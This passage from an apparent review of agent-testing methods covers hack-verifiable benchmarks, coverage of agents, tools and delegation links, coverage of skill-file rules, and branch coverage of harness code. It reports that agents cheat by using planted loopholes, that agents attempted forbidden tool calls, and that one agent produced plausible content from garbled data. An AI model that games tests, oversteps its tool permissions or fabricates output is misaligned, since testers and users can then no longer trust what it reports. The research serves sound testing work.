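The verdict on a run is also less certain, because two different programs can both be good answers to one request, so the tester has no single correct output to compare against. Testers often ask another language model to judge the run, which adds the judge's errors to the agent's. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating. It builds known loopholes into coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the verdict dependable for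 planted loopholes, much as mutation testing does for planted faults, but gives less assurance about loopholes that nobody planned.

### Covering agents, tools and delegation links

Testers have no space of states to divide up, so they have looked for other things to cover. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, count the parts that developers declare in a system of several agents. In their customer-service example, a triage agent passes the customer to an agent that answers questions or one that changes seats, and both can pass the customer back. The question-answering and seat agents each have one tool and may not use the other's, and the triage agent may use neither. The 13 items to cover are three agents, two permitted pairs of agent and tool, four forbidden pairs and four delegation links. Coverage is the share of these items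 that at least one test exercises.

Ten such systems contained 403 items. For each permitted pair and delegation link, a language model wrote a request meant to trigger it without naming the tool or agent. The model had up to five attempts and could see the result of each. It needed four attempts to get one agent to hand a conversation to a Spanish-speaking agent, because the first agent kept answering the request itself.

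The tests exercised 45 of the 65 permitted pairs and 31 of the 41 delegation links. The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but the results for the individual systems add up to the lower figures. Eleven of the 20 missed pairs were in one system, and many of those were missed because the test program could not call what the system had listed as a tool.

For forbidden pairs, the requests encouraged an agent to use a tool it should not use, and agents tried to do so in 23 of 248 cases. This count seems slightly too low. Under the paper's definition of coverage, an item counts no matter which test exercises it, but the customer-service system scored zero even though its triage agent attempted a forbidden call during a test aimed at a different agent.

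These attempts are real rule violations, and conventional tests of the permitted tools would have missed them. But Kahani and Bagherzadeh did not compare high-coverage test sets with low-coverage ones, so they did not show that higher coverage exposes more failed runs. They also ran each experiment only once, with dummy tools. When they made a tool return garbled data, the agent sometimes produced plausible-looking content from it, and the test still passed.

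### Covering the instructions in a skill file

Tan and colleagues also use their rules to measure coverage. A rule counts as covered if its condition comes up in a run, whether or not the agent obeys it. The spreadsheet rule, for example, is uncovered if the agent never adds a calculated value. Across the 202 skill files attached to the 87 tasks, average coverage was between 38.7 and 45.5 percent for the five combinations of model and harness, so more than half of the written instructions typically went untested.

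With all five combinations, successful runs covered more of the rules than failed runs did, by an average of 10 percentage points. This is probably because an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the situations that later instructions deal with, just as a Cart-Pole agent that drops the pole early visits fewer states. Tan and colleagues compared single runs. They did not test whether a set of tasks that covers more rules reveals more failures than an equally large set that covers fewer, which is what a tester needs to know. A tester can still use their measure to decide what to test next, because each uncovered rule describes a situation that a new task could create.

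### Covering the code around the model

The harness is ordinary code, so testers can apply branch coverage and mutation testing to it directly. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* examined ten open-source agents and found that the developers' tests covered an average of 41 percent of the branches that depend on the model's output, with individual agents ranging from 7 to 83 percent.

The tests detected only 34 percent of planted faults. About 38 percent of the faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26 percent were in code that the tests ran without detecting a problem. A tester can plant a fault here by changing a line, without training a new group of agents, and can replace the model with prepared replies so that the code behaves the same way each time.

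This study comes closest to showing that tests with better coverage find more faults. Its test generator, HarnessTester, raised branch coverage by 25 percentage points on average. A version without information about how the parts of the harness fit together gained about half as much. In a separate experiment on 250 past bugs, the full version found 43, the reduced version found 15, and the best existing tool found two. Coverage and bug detection rose together, but the extra information also made the tests more realistic, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of coverage. Each tool also received the location of the bug, down to the function or class, which a developer would not normally know.

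The study did not measure how many failed runs these code bugs cause. Some would affect a run even if the model made no mistake. HarnessTester found that Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, could save a password or access key in its history file because the code that removes secrets skipped lists inside other lists. The agent could complete its task and still leave the secret where others might read it.
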